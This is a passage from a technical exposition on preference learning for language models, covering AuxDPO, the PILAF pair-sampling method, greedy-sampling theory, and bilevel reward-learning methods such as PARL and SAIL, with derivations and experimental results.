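Yang and colleagues add constraints that push the policy toward the response people prefer. In this example, raising the better response's probability to 50% lowers the policy value from 0.295 to 0.277. A developer may still want that outcome, but choosing it amounts to deciding that the original $\beta$ was too large.

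Gopalan and colleagues propose a repair, AuxDPO, that follows more closely from the policy-aware gradient. It adds an adjustable correction $\delta$ to the implicit reward of each response in the data, so the comparisons no longer have to be explained by the policy alone. The correction must satisfy

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[\delta(y)\,\nabla\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\big] = 0,$$

where the gradient is taken at the reference policy's parameters. For large $\beta$ the trained policy stays close to the reference policy, and this is then the same condition that makes the policy-aware gradient vanish, with $\delta$ in place of the error $r^* - r_\theta$. AuxDPO thus leaves in $\delta$ only those errors that have no first-order effect on the policy value. With unlimited data, it recovers the best policy in the class to any desired accuracy as $\beta$ grows.

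In practice, AuxDPO replaces the condition with a penalty computed on the training responses. A language model usually has far more parameters than the dataset has responses, so the gradients of different responses are likely to be linearly independent. In that case only $\delta = 0$ satisfies the condition exactly, so a very strong penalty turns AuxDPO back into DPO. The benefit over DPO depends on using a moderate penalty, and the theory does not determine how strong it should be.

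After training on UltraFeedback, Llama-3.1-8B correctly answered 39% of the questions in MMLU-Pro, a multi-subject exam, with AuxDPO and 27% with DPO, compared with 25% without either. When trained on part of MMLU-Pro itself, it scored 52% with AuxDPO and 47% with DPO. These accuracy figures do not measure the regret that AuxDPO is designed to reduce.

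## Which responses to have labelled

A developer cannot easily follow the policy-aware gradient, because a single label gives no unbiased estimate of a reward gap. But the developer can choose the sampling distribution $\mu$, which affects the Bradley-Terry gradient. Feng and colleagues note that large developers have published little about how they choose $\mu$. Anthropic's 2022 report mentions taking responses from models at different stages of training, and Meta's Llama 2 report mentions using different sampling temperatures, but neither gives further details. Feng and colleagues propose PILAF, a method that selects pairs so that ordinary Bradley-Terry training approximately follows the policy-aware gradient.

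### Matching the two gradients

For each pair, the Bradley-Terry gradient uses the error in the choice probability, and the policy-aware gradient uses the error in the reward gap. If the predicted gap $\Delta r$ is close to the true gap $\Delta r^*$, a first-order Taylor expansion connects the two errors:

$$\sigma(\Delta r^*) - \sigma(\Delta r) \approx \sigma'(\Delta r)\,\big(\Delta r^* - \Delta r\big).$$

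The logistic function therefore shrinks each error by its slope at the predicted gap. Showing the pair to annotators $1/\sigma'(\Delta r)$ times as often cancels the shrinkage. The policy-aware gradient also averages over pairs from the current policy $\pi$, so the right sampling distribution is

$$\mu(y,y') \;\propto\; \frac{\pi(y)\,\pi(y')}{\sigma'(\Delta r)}.$$

The slope is 0.25 at a gap of 0 and 0.018 at a gap of 4. Compared with plain sampling from the policy, this distribution raises the frequency of pairs with a predicted gap of 4 about 14 times as much as it does for pairs with equal scores.

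A developer cannot list every pair of possible responses and sample from this formula directly. But the inverse slope is a sum of simple terms:

$$\frac{1}{\sigma'(\Delta r)} = 2 + e^{\Delta r} + e^{-\Delta r}, \qquad e^{\Delta r} = e^{r(y)}\,e^{-r(y')}.$$

The constant 2 corresponds to ordinary pairs from $\pi$. In each of the other terms, one response comes from a version of the policy tilted towards high rewards and the other from a version tilted towards low rewards:

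$$\pi^+(y) = \frac{\pi(y)\,e^{r(y)}}{Z^+}, \qquad \pi^-(y) = \frac{\pi(y)\,e^{-r(y)}}{Z^-}.$$

Here $Z^+$ and $Z^-$ are the averages of $e^{r}$ and $e^{-r}$ over responses from $\pi$. The theoretical version of the method, T-PILAF, draws one response from $\pi^+$ and one from $\pi^-$ with probability

$$p_0(x) = \frac{Z^+ Z^-}{1 + Z^+ Z^-},$$

and otherwise draws both from $\pi$. The product $Z^+Z^-$ is never below 1, so at least half of the pairs are tilted, and the share grows as the policy's responses differ more in score.

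Suppose the policy gives two responses equally often and the model's scores for them differ by 4. With plain sampling, half of the pairs contain both responses. The rest contain the same response twice, so their labels are wasted. T-PILAF uses a tilted pair with probability 0.93, and 93% of all its pairs contain both responses.

Prompts need a correction too. The factor $1/\sigma'$ is larger on average for prompts where scores vary widely, but turning $\mu$ into a probability distribution for each prompt removes that difference. T-PILAF restores it by multiplying each prompt's loss by

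$$\omega(x) = \frac{1 + Z^+(x)\,Z^-(x)}{\bar Z},$$

where $\bar Z$ is the average of the numerator over prompts.

With these pairs and weights, Theorem 4.1 of Feng and colleagues gives

$$\nabla\mathcal{L} = -\frac{\beta}{\bar Z}\,\nabla J + T_2, \qquad \|T_2\| \le C\;\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\pi}\big[(\Delta r^* - \Delta r)^2\big].$$

Apart from the remainder $T_2$, lowering the Bradley-Terry loss raises the policy value as fast as possible. If rewards are at most $R$ in size and reward gradients are at most $G$, then $C = 0.1\,(1 + e^{2R})\,G/\bar Z$. The factor $0.1\,(1+e^{2R})$ is 0.84 for $R = 1$ and about 40 for $R = 3$, so the guarantee weakens quickly as $R$ grows.

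The theorem applies to the parameters at which the developer drew the pairs. Each update changes the policy and its scores, so old pairs gradually lose the property. The developer therefore has to keep collecting labels during training.

### Precision when the class contains the true reward

The gradient result assumes unlimited labels. To study finite samples, Feng and colleagues assume that the reward class contains $r^*$, so that some parameter vector $\theta^*$ reproduces it. Their Lemma 4.4 covers any sampling distribution. Let $g$ be the difference between the two responses' reward gradients at $\theta^*$. After $n$ comparisons, the covariance of the error in the fitted parameters is at most a constant times $\Sigma^{-1}/n$, where

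$$\Sigma = \mathbb{E}\big[\omega(x)\,\sigma'(\Delta r^*)\,g\,g^\top\big].$$

A label is therefore most informative when the two responses are similar in quality, which makes $\sigma'$ large, and when their gradients differ greatly, which makes $g$ large. These conditions can conflict. A pair with a true gap of 4 is as informative as an evenly matched pair only if its gradient difference is about 3.8 times as large.

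T-PILAF samples pairs in inverse proportion to the slope, which roughly cancels $\sigma'$. By Theorem 4.2, $\Sigma$ then becomes the covariance of the reward gradient over responses from the best policy $\pi^*$. Theorem 4.3 shows that the same matrix describes how the policy value curves around its maximum:

$$\nabla^2 J(\pi^*) = -\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi^*}\big(\nabla r^*\big).$$

Labels thus determine the parameters most precisely in the directions where an error reduces policy value most. Because the two matrices cancel, the regret for large $n$ is at most a constant times $\chi^2_d/n$, where $\chi^2_d$ is a chi-square variable with $d$ degrees of freedom, one per parameter. Its mean is $d$, so expected regret is at most of order $d/n$.

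Feng and colleagues describe this efficiency as independent of problem details, but the constant contains $1/\beta$ and the largest value of $Z^+Z^-$, both of which vary between problems. Their proof computes the covariance under the policy that generated the data, but its last line replaces that policy with the best policy, $\pi^*$. The two covariances are close only if the policy that generated the data is already near $\pi^*$.

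Matching the curvature of $J$ also doesn't guarantee the most information per label. Suppose three responses are equally likely and equally good, and the reward model is $r = wf$ with $f = 0, 1, 2$. At the true weight, $w = 0$, T-PILAF draws two responses independently and uniformly. A third of the pairs are identical, and the average squared difference in $f$ is 4/3. Always comparing the first response with the third gives a squared difference of 4, so each label carries three times as much information about $w$.

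### The three-response example under other samplers

The best pairs to label when the reward class is correct may be poor choices when it is misspecified. The three-response example shows this. Its best response is $b$ and its worst is $c$, but no reward of the form $r = wf$ ranks $b$ first. The next table gives the maximum-likelihood fit with unlimited labels. Where the pairs depend on the policy, the developer repeatedly fits the reward and draws new pairs until the weight $w$ stops changing.

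| Pairs labelled | Fitted $w$ | Policy value $J$ |
|---|---|---|
| 90% $a$ with $b$, 10% $b$ with $c$ | 0.71 | −0.4405 |
| Only $a$ with $c$ | −0.50 | 0.0425 |
| All three pairs equally often | −0.43 | 0.0511 |
| Both responses from the current policy | −0.29 | 0.0543 |
| T-PILAF | −0.30 | 0.0545 |
| One from the current policy, one from the reference | −0.35 | 0.0549 |
| *Policy-aware optimum* | −0.33 | 0.0550 |

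Comparing only $a$ with $c$ was the most informative choice when the class was correct, but here it gives the second-lowest value. The fit matches the gap between those two responses exactly and ignores $b$, which the policy gives about 30% of the time.

T-PILAF starts with the uniform fit, because at $w = 0$ all scores are equal and both tilted policies equal the reference. If the developer discards old labels and refits after each round, the weight goes from −0.43 to −0.25 to −0.32, then settles near −0.30. It stops short of the optimum because the remainder $T_2$ is not zero there, although $\nabla J$ is.

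T-PILAF's correction for the slope makes little difference here. At $w = -0.30$ no predicted gap exceeds 0.6 in size, and the slope at a gap of 0.6 is 0.229, close to its maximum of 0.25. T-PILAF therefore draws nearly the same pairs as plain sampling from the policy. The correction should matter more where predicted gaps are large. The mixture of current and reference responses comes closest to the optimum, but the last three samplers differ by less than 0.001 in $J$, and their order could easily change in another example.

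### From theory to a language model

Computing $Z^+$ and $Z^-$ for a language model would require many samples per prompt. PILAF, the practical version, sets both to 1. It drops the prompt weights and uses tilted pairs half the time.

Feng and colleagues justify this by noting that a small $\beta$ keeps $e^{r}$ close to 1, since DPO defines the reward as $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. But the correct share of tilted pairs depends on how widely the rewards vary across responses to the same prompt. If they are normally distributed with standard deviation $s$, then $Z^+Z^- = e^{s^2}$, and the correct share is 56% for $s = 0.5$, 73% for $s = 1$ and 98% for $s = 2$. A small $\beta$ keeps $s$ small only while the policy's log-probabilities stay fairly close to the reference's.

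The definition of the DPO reward also makes the tilted policies easy to write down, because multiplying $\pi$ by $e^{r}$ is the same as multiplying it by $(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})^\beta$. PILAF applies this rule to each token. A language model produces a logit for every possible next token, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities. With $h_\theta$ and $h_{\text{ref}}$ as the logits of the current and reference policies, the next-token distributions are

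$$\pi^+ = \mathrm{softmax}\big((1+\beta)\,h_\theta - \beta\,h_{\text{ref}}\big), \qquad \pi^- = \mathrm{softmax}\big((1-\beta)\,h_\theta + \beta\,h_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

$\pi^-$ lies between the current policy and the reference, while $\pi^+$ lies beyond the current policy, further from the reference in the direction training has already taken. In the exact version, the same reward would induce $\pi^+$ if $\beta$ were replaced by $\beta/(1+\beta)$, and $\pi^-$ if it were replaced by $\beta/(1-\beta)$. At $\beta = 0.1$, these values are 0.091 and 0.111. At $\beta = 1$, as in the three-response example, $\pi^-$ is the reference policy.

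The probability of any single token changes only a little. Suppose only two tokens are possible, and the current policy gives the first a probability of 60% while the reference gives it 30%. With $\beta = 0.1$, $\pi^+$ gives the first token 63% and $\pi^-$ gives it 57%. Over hundreds of tokens, these shifts can add up to quite different responses.

Tilting token by token only approximates the exact $\pi^+$, which would give more probability to an opening whose likely continuations score well. The token-level rule uses only the two policies' probabilities for the next token.

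PILAF needs no more labels than plain sampling, but generating the responses takes 1.5 times as much compute on average. Each response in an ordinary pair requires running one model. Each response in a tilted pair requires running both models, which doubles the compute, and half the pairs are tilted.

### Experiments with a simulated labeller

Feng and colleagues tested PILAF on Llama-3.1-8B. They first fine-tuned it on the preferred responses in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of dialogues about helpfulness and harmlessness, to obtain the reference policy. They then trained the model with DPO ($\beta = 0.1$) on new responses to the dataset's 161,000 prompts. The gold model, a public reward model called Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, supplied preferences but not scores during training.

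In iterative DPO, the current policy answers all the prompts, the labeller compares the answers, and training then uses the whole batch. In the first iteration, the policy still equals the reference, so PILAF is identical to plain sampling. The comparison therefore covers the second iteration, with every method starting from the same policy. In online DPO, each training step uses newly generated and labelled pairs.

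There were two other baselines. Best-of-eight generates eight responses and has the labeller compare the ones with the highest and lowest DPO reward. The hybrid method draws one response from the current policy and one from the reference, and uses a modified loss that encourages exploration.

| Setting | Sampling method | True reward | KL divergence | $J$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative | Plain | −10.16 | 35.20 | −13.68 |
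| | Best-of-eight | −10.13 | 32.38 | −13.37 |
| | Hybrid | −10.51 | 22.86 | −12.80 |
| | PILAF | −9.80 | 25.01 | −12.30 |
| Online | Plain | −4.96 | 21.50 | −7.11 |
| | Best-of-eight | −5.54 | 12.35 | −6.77 |
| | Hybrid | −6.42 | 16.46 | −8.96 |
| | PILAF | −4.88 | 15.42 | −6.42 |

PILAF has the highest policy value in both settings. (The online hybrid method's value of −8.96 does not match its reward and divergence, which give −8.07, but the method comes last either way.) In the iterative setting, PILAF reached the baselines' final reward about halfway through training, which Feng and colleagues count as a reduction of around 40% in labels and computation.

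Most of PILAF's advantage over plain sampling comes from a lower divergence from the reference rather than from better responses. In the iterative setting, the smaller KL penalty accounts for 1.02 of the 1.38 improvement in $J$. In the online setting, it accounts for 0.61 of 0.69, and the rewards differ by 0.08. If two responses differed in reward by that much, the Bradley-Terry model would predict that people prefer the better one 52% of the time. A developer who cares little about staying near the reference would gain much less from PILAF than the values of $J$ suggest.

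In a further test, online DPO started from a policy that had overfitted a fixed dataset. PILAF reached a $J$ of −6.19, compared with −7.28 for best-of-eight and −7.93 for plain sampling. Its reward was 0.41 higher than plain sampling's, and its divergence was 26.45 rather than 39.85. The choice of responses should matter most in cases like this, because the policy starts with large errors that its own typical responses may not expose.

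The tables give one figure per method, with no measure of variation between runs. The labeller was also favourable to the theory, since it followed the Bradley-Terry model, and it was built from the same Llama model as the policy. The responses did not come exactly from the distributions in the formulas, because generation left out the least likely tokens and, in the iterative setting, used a temperature of 0.7.

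These runs all used DPO, so they do not test PILAF on a separate reward model. Feng and colleagues describe an extension to PPO and argue that their theorems still hold if policy optimisation is exact. The practical version would still tilt the policy using the logits of the current and reference policies. If PPO stops well short of the induced policy, as Monteiro Paes and colleagues' experiments suggest it often does, these logits will not reflect the reward model's scores, and the sampling correction will be wrong.

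### Why plain sampling may already be efficient

Several theoretical results suggest that greedy sampling is enough for a developer to learn quickly. Greedy sampling means fitting the reward to all the labels so far and then sampling from the policy it induces. The policy is still random, and the sampling is greedy only in that the developer adds no bonus to the fitted reward for responses whose reward is uncertain.

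In most sequential decision problems, greedy methods can fail because an agent that underrates a good action after a few unlucky trials may never try it again. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang et al., 2025) shows that the KL penalty prevents this by limiting how rare a response can become. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, every induced policy gives each response at least $e^{-1/\beta}$ times its probability under the reference policy. Any response that the reference policy can give can therefore still be sampled, however badly the current reward model rates it.

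Their algorithm uses one comparison per round, between a response from the current policy and one from the reference. Over $T$ rounds, its total regret grows in proportion to $\log T$. The best earlier bound for general preferences, which need not follow any reward function, grew with $\sqrt{T}$ and required deliberate exploration. Wu and colleagues also prove that a fixed dataset of order $1/\varepsilon$ comparisons is enough for a regret of $\varepsilon$ if the data cover the best policy well. Both results assume that the model class contains the true preferences.

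The bound on total regret also grows with the eluder dimension, a measure of how often new comparisons can surprise a model that fits all the earlier ones. This can be very large for a flexible class such as a neural network. Wang, Hong and Wang (2026), in *When Greedy Sampling Explores*, remove this dependence. They first consider an agent that observes a noisy reward for each response instead of a comparison, and prove a bound of order

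$$\frac{1}{\beta}\,e^{2/\beta}\,\log T\,\log\frac{NT}{\delta},$$

where $N$ is the number of candidate reward functions and $\delta$ is the allowed probability of failure. They then extend the approach to comparisons.

The proof first bounds the regret in each round by $1/\beta$ times the fitted reward's average squared error under a policy that the KL penalty keeps close to the reference. Such a policy gives any response at most $e^{2/\beta}$ times as often as an earlier policy did, so a reward that fits the earlier data well cannot be far wrong on the new policy's responses. The average squared error therefore shrinks roughly as $1/t$ after $t$ rounds, and summing this over $T$ rounds gives a total of about $\log T$.

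The exponential factor is 7.4 at $\beta = 1$ but about 485 million at $\beta = 0.1$. Since rewards lie between 0 and 1, regret can never exceed 2 in a round, and at $\beta = 0.1$ the bound improves on that limit only after about two trillion rounds, ignoring constants. This does not show that greedy sampling performs badly, because an upper bound can be very loose, but the theory guarantees little at the penalties developers typically use. Wang and colleagues find the same trade-off when they compare greedy sampling with methods that add an exploration bonus. The guarantee is better for greedy sampling when the penalty is strong and for the bonus methods as it weakens.

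*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) explains why on-policy data, meaning responses from the policy being trained, can be much more useful than a fixed dataset. It studies DPO run in rounds, each with a new batch of labels. Its coverage measure, $C$, compares how much the responses' features vary under the best policy and under the sampling policy. A large $C$ means the sampling policy rarely produces the contrasts needed to identify the best policy.

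If the first batch is large enough relative to $C$, the updated policy is closer to the best one. Its responses then have better coverage, so the next batch of the same size is more informative and brings the policy closer still. The distance shrinks by a constant factor per round until it reaches a limit set by the batch size. Coverage does not improve when the dataset is fixed and drawn from the starting policy.

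To reach a parameter error of $\varepsilon$, a fixed dataset needs at least on the order of $C/\varepsilon^2$ comparisons in the worst case. On-policy DPO needs about the larger of $R^2/\varepsilon^2$ and $C\log(R/\varepsilon)$, where $R$ now limits the size of the parameters. For $C = 10{,}000$, $R = 10$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, ignoring constants, that is a million comparisons for the fixed dataset and about 46,000 for on-policy DPO. The first on-policy batch must still contain on the order of $C$ comparisons. If the starting policy hardly ever gives a good response, finding one still takes many samples, even with on-policy sampling.

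Kim and colleagues also propose a sampling scheme that needs only two rounds and a number of comparisons that does not depend on $C$. Half of each batch comes from the current policy, and the other half from a fixed distribution chosen before training to limit the largest uncertainty in the reward of any response. In the three-response example, this distribution would assign probability one half to each of $a$ and $c$, and zero to $b$. But computing it requires solving an optimisation problem for every prompt over all possible responses, which is impractical for free text. As the table above shows, comparing $a$ with $c$ is also less suitable when the reward class is wrong. The analysis assumes that the best policy belongs to the class being fitted, and that its log-probabilities relative to the reference are linear in known features.

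*Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (Kang, 2026) obtains the fastest rates by using a weaker criterion, which considers only whether the fitted reward ranks the best response first. When both responses are drawn from the current policy, total regret under this criterion stays below a fixed limit however long training continues. With a fixed dataset from the reference policy, expected regret falls exponentially with the number of comparisons.

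This criterion suits a developer who uses the reward model to pick one answer from many, but unlike $J$, it ignores how often the trained policy gives each response. Kang also assumes that, for every reward function in the class, the best response beats all others by at least a fixed margin. That is hard to defend for free text, where changing one word often produces an equally good answer. In the three-response example, every negative weight puts $a$ first, so picking the top-scoring response never gives $b$.

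These results leave less for PILAF to improve when the reward class is correct. PILAF's guarantee also has regret shrinking in proportion to $1/n$, so any advantage over greedy sampling is in the constant factor. A better constant can still be worth a lot when labels are expensive, and the 40% saving in the iterative experiment is an improvement of this kind. The results do not cover a misspecified class, where the choice of pairs matters even with unlimited labels. The experiments of Feng and colleagues do not settle whether greedy sampling is as good in practice, because their hybrid baseline draws pairs as Wu and colleagues do but uses a modified loss that adds exploration, which is unnecessary according to the greedy results.

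### Training a judge on the policy's own responses

The same question arises for reward models that write out their reasoning. Raychev and colleagues studied such models, called thinking judges, which were trained on human-written stories and then used to compare stories written by a language model. Training a judge on the policy's own responses would avoid this mismatch.

In *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026) compare on-policy and off-policy training for such judges. They first use reinforcement learning to train a language model to judge answers, basing its reward on verdicts they can check. The judge then compares several of the policy's answers at a time, and these comparisons provide the reward for training the policy. The tasks include mathematics and physics problems, as well as instruction-following, which has no automatic check.

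Judges trained on-policy gave better results than judges trained off-policy or language models only prompted to act as judges, including the larger GPT-OSS-120B. The comparison with off-policy judges is more relevant here, because the prompted judges lacked the extra training altogether. It supports the general case for labelling responses like those the policy gives, but not PILAF's particular choice of pairs. The judges learned from verdicts with a known correct answer, so the results may not carry over to noisy human preferences.

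## Methods that differentiate through policy training

PILAF approximates the policy-aware gradient by changing which pairs people compare. A developer can instead calculate how policy training responds to a change in the reward model, and update the reward model accordingly. This is a bilevel optimisation problem, which means that one optimisation problem contains another. The inner problem trains the policy's parameters $\theta$ for a given reward, and the outer problem adjusts the reward model's parameters $\phi$:

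$$\max_\phi\; G\big(\phi,\theta^*(\phi)\big), \qquad \theta^*(\phi) = \arg\max_\theta V(\phi,\theta).$$

Here $V$ is the objective of policy training, which is the average score under $r_\phi$, usually minus a KL penalty, and $G$ is the outer objective. The hypergradient is the derivative of $G$ with respect to $\phi$, including the effect of $\phi$ on the trained policy.

### Two outer objectives

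$G$ can be the measured value of the trained policy. *PARL* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a designer who decides where to put a workbench. A robot arm learns to carry parts to it, and the designer measures how much energy the arm uses. Reward shaping has the same form. The developer knows the true objective but trains the agent on a modified reward that is easier to learn from, and adjusts that reward until the agent does well on the true objective.

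For RLHF, PARL uses a different outer objective. The trained policy generates pairs of responses, people label them, and $G$ is the log-likelihood of the labels under the reward model:

$$G_{\text{like}}(\phi) = \mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\pi_{\theta^*(\phi)}}\Big[\log\sigma\big(r_\phi(y_w) - r_\phi(y_l)\big)\Big].$$

This is the Bradley-Terry log-likelihood for responses sampled from the induced policy. It measures how well the reward model predicts choices between those responses, not how good they are.

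The two objectives are easy to confuse. Chakraborty and colleagues describe the outer problem as a test of whether the policy is aligned, but their RLHF formula tests the reward model's predictions. *Principled Penalty-based Methods for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning and RLHF* (Shen, Yang and Chen, 2024) describes the goal of RLHF as finding a reward whose optimal policy behaves as desired, which is a value objective.

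Developers often alternate between training a policy, collecting comparisons of its behaviour and refitting the reward model. The refit treats the comparisons as fixed data, although a different reward would have led to a different policy and therefore to different comparisons. Chakraborty and colleagues say this makes the refit's objective incorrect and causes misaligned policies, and they argue for the likelihood objective on that basis.

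### Deriving the PARL hypergradient

Let $U_\phi(y)$ be the outer score of a response, so that $G$ is the average of $U_\phi$ over the trained policy's responses. The parameters $\phi$ affect both the score and the policy, so the product rule gives two terms:

$$\nabla_\phi G = \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\phi U_\phi(y)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[U_\phi(y)\,\nabla_\phi\log\pi_{\theta^*(\phi)}(y)\big].$$

The second term, the score-function term, increases the probability of responses with a high outer score. For the likelihood objective, $U_\phi$ is the log-likelihood of a labelled pair, and the score-function term contains the log-probabilities of both responses. For an agent that acts over many steps, $\log\pi$ is a sum over its actions.

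If $U$ is the measured value of a response, it does not depend on $\phi$, so the first term is zero and the hypergradient is just the score-function term. With the likelihood objective, the first term is the ordinary Bradley-Terry gradient on the policy's own pairs, and PARL adds the score-function term.

To compute the score-function term, we need to know how the trained policy changes with the reward. By the chain rule,

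$$\nabla_\phi\log\pi_{\theta^*(\phi)}(y) = \nabla_\phi\theta^*(\phi)\;\nabla_\theta\log\pi_{\theta^*}(y).$$

The matrix $\nabla_\phi\theta^*$ comes from the implicit function theorem. At the inner optimum, $\nabla_\theta V(\phi,\theta^*(\phi)) = 0$. This remains true as $\phi$ changes, so the derivative of the left-hand side with respect to $\phi$ is also zero:

$$\nabla^2_{\phi\theta}V + \nabla_\phi\theta^*\;\nabla^2_\theta V = 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \nabla_\phi\theta^* = -\nabla^2_{\phi\theta}V\,\big(\nabla^2_\theta V\big)^{-1}.$$

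The mixed derivative $\nabla^2_{\phi\theta}V$ describes how a change in the reward changes the gradient of $V$ with respect to the policy's parameters. The inverse Hessian $(\nabla^2_\theta V)^{-1}$ converts that change into a shift in the optimum, which is larger in directions where $V$ is flatter.

A case with two responses shows how this works. Let $\phi$ be the reward gap in favour of the better response, and let $\theta$ be the policy's log-odds of giving it. The reference policy has log-odds $\theta_{\text{ref}}$. Then

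$$\frac{\partial V}{\partial\theta} = \sigma'(\theta)\big[\phi - \beta(\theta-\theta_{\text{ref}})\big],$$

which is zero at $\theta^* = \theta_{\text{ref}} + \phi/\beta$. At that point the mixed derivative is $\sigma'(\theta^*)$ and the second derivative is $-\beta\sigma'(\theta^*)$, so the theorem gives $d\theta^*/d\phi = 1/\beta$, as it should.

PARL's formulas leave out the KL penalty. With $\beta = 0$, the derivative above is $\sigma'(\theta)\phi$, which is nonzero at every finite $\theta$ unless the two rewards are equal. The optimal policy always gives the better response, which requires infinite log-odds, so the implicit function theorem does not apply. The KL penalty therefore helps make the hypergradient well defined.

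### The A-PARL algorithm

A-PARL, the algorithm that Chakraborty and colleagues propose, repeats these steps:

1. Hold the reward model fixed and take $K$ policy-gradient steps, using newly sampled trajectories at each step.
2. Compute the mixed derivative and the Hessian at the resulting parameters $\theta^K$, which stand in for $\theta^*$.
3. Combine them with the outer scores of the policy's trajectories to estimate the hypergradient.
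4. Take one step on the reward model's parameters and return to step 1.

Substituting $\theta^K$ for $\theta^*$ can cause large errors. In the two-response case, suppose $\beta = 0.1$, the reward gap is 3 and $\theta_{\text{ref}} = -1$, so the reference policy gives the better response 27% of the time. The correct derivative of $\theta^*$ is 10, but at the start of training the formula gives −0.78 because $V$ curves upwards there. The developer would conclude that raising a response's reward makes the policy less likely to give it.

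In their convergence proof, Chakraborty and colleagues avoid such errors by increasing the number of policy steps each round, with $K = t+1$ in round $t$. A thousand reward updates then require about 500,000 policy steps. Assuming exact derivatives, they prove that the average squared hypergradient after $T$ rounds is at most of order $1/T$. The algorithm therefore approaches a reward that small changes no longer improve, though it may not be the best one.

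The published formula for the Hessian also omits a term. Differentiating an average reward twice gives

$$\nabla^2_\theta V = \mathbb{E}\big[r\,\nabla^2_\theta\log\pi\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[r\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi^\top\big],$$

but PARL includes only the first part. For a policy with one logit per response, that part equals the average reward times a fixed negative matrix. Adding a constant to every reward would then change the Hessian and could reverse its sign, although it cannot affect which policy is best. The full formula does not have this problem.

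In 2023, Chakraborty and colleagues tested A-PARL on simulated robots, including a two-legged walker and an arm that opened doors or pressed buttons. A simulated teacher compared trajectories by their true reward, with some randomness and mistakes. The researchers reported that A-PARL needed up to 63% fewer samples than earlier preference-based methods and performed nearly as well as an agent trained on the true reward. After 500,000 steps in the door task, the arm trained with A-PARL opened the door, while the arm trained with PEBBLE, an earlier method, got stuck.

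These experiments used first-order approximations, so they do not test the full hypergradient. The other baseline, PEBBLE with a data-augmentation method called SURF, used only limited augmentation, and Chakraborty and colleagues acknowledge that more augmentation would have improved it significantly.

### Replacing the Hessian with a penalty

A language model with a billion parameters has a Hessian with $10^{18}$ entries. Developers can avoid storing it, but they still have to estimate second derivatives from sampled text and solve a very large system of equations. Much of the later work is therefore about computing a hypergradient with only first derivatives.

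Shen and colleagues turn the inner problem into a penalty. The penalty measures how far a policy falls short of the best policy for the current reward, and a coefficient $\lambda$ sets its strength:

$$\max_{\phi,\theta}\; G(\phi,\theta) - \lambda\big[V(\phi,\theta^*(\phi)) - V(\phi,\theta)\big].$$

Let $\theta_\lambda$ be the best $\theta$ for a given $\phi$. The gradient with respect to the reward is then

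$$\nabla_\phi G(\phi,\theta_\lambda) + \lambda\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\theta_\lambda}}[\nabla r_\phi] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\theta^*}}[\nabla r_\phi]\Big).$$

It contains no derivative of $\theta^*$. Because $\theta^*$ already maximises $V$, a small change in it has no first-order effect on $V$.

In practice, the developer trains two policies. One maximises the reward model's score, and the other maximises that score plus $1/\lambda$ times the outer objective. If the second policy gives a response more often than the first, the update raises the reward model's score for that response.

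We can check this on the three-response example, using the policy value $J$ as the outer objective. At the maximum-likelihood weight of 0.71, the exact gradient is −0.82. The penalty formula gives −0.75 with $\lambda = 10$ and −0.81 with $\lambda = 100$, so a larger $\lambda$ is more accurate. But it also makes the two policies more similar, so the difference between them is harder to measure. For the sampling error to be no larger than the difference, the developer needs about 190 responses from each policy with $\lambda = 10$ and about 16,000 with $\lambda = 100$.

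Shen and colleagues analyse two penalties. The value penalty is the shortfall in the formula above, and keeping it below $\delta$ requires a $\lambda$ of at least order $1/\delta$. The Bellman penalty uses the Bellman error, which measures how far a policy is from satisfying the equations that define an optimal one. For this penalty, a $\lambda$ of order $1/\sqrt{\delta}$ is enough to keep its own measure of suboptimality below $\delta$. Shen and colleagues prove that their algorithm converges, but they measure convergence in iterations, not samples.

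Regularising the policy's objective is another way to avoid strong assumptions about its shape. Even when $V$ is not concave in $\theta$, a KL or entropy term can ensure that only one policy is optimal. In the single-step case, the closed-form gradient derived earlier is a hypergradient obtained with such a term, and it contains only averages of reward gradients. *Bilevel Reinforcement Learning via the Development of Hyper-gradient without Lower-Level Convexity* (Yang, Gao and Yuan, 2025) extended the idea to agents that act over many steps. Zeng, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) note in *A Hessian-Free Actor-Critic Algorithm for Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning* that Yang, Gao and Yuan's method needs no second derivatives but retrains the policy almost to convergence before each outer update.

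Zeng and colleagues remove the inner loop. At every iteration, their algorithm updates the reward model, the penalty method's two policies, and an estimate of each policy's future reward. The reward model takes the smallest steps, so the policies can keep up with it. The algorithm also adds an entropy bonus to the policy's objective and gradually reduces it, so that the result solves the original problem, which has no bonus.

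On the schedule used in the proof, the weight of the bonus takes the first million iterations to halve. To halve the bound on the squared hypergradient, the algorithm needs about 1,000 times as many samples if the bonus shrinks on this schedule, but only eight times as many if the bonus stays fixed. The fixed-bonus result is more relevant to RLHF, where developers want to keep the KL penalty. An entropy bonus of weight $\beta$ is equivalent to a KL penalty if the developer also adds $\beta\log\pi_{\text{ref}}$ to the reward.

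### Fitting the policy directly with SAIL

Ding, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *SAIL*, avoid the inner problem altogether. They use DPO's implicit reward, for which every policy is already the exact optimum, so no inner training remains. The likelihood objective becomes

$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\pi_\theta}\big[F_\theta(y_w,y_l)\big], \qquad F_\theta = \log\sigma\Big(\beta\log\tfrac{\pi_\theta(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)} - \beta\log\tfrac{\pi_\theta(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}\Big).$$

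The parameters $\theta$ affect both the pairs and their likelihood, so the gradient again has two terms:

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[F_\theta\,\big(\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_w)+\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_l)\big)\big]}_{T_1} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla F_\theta\big]}_{T_2}.$$

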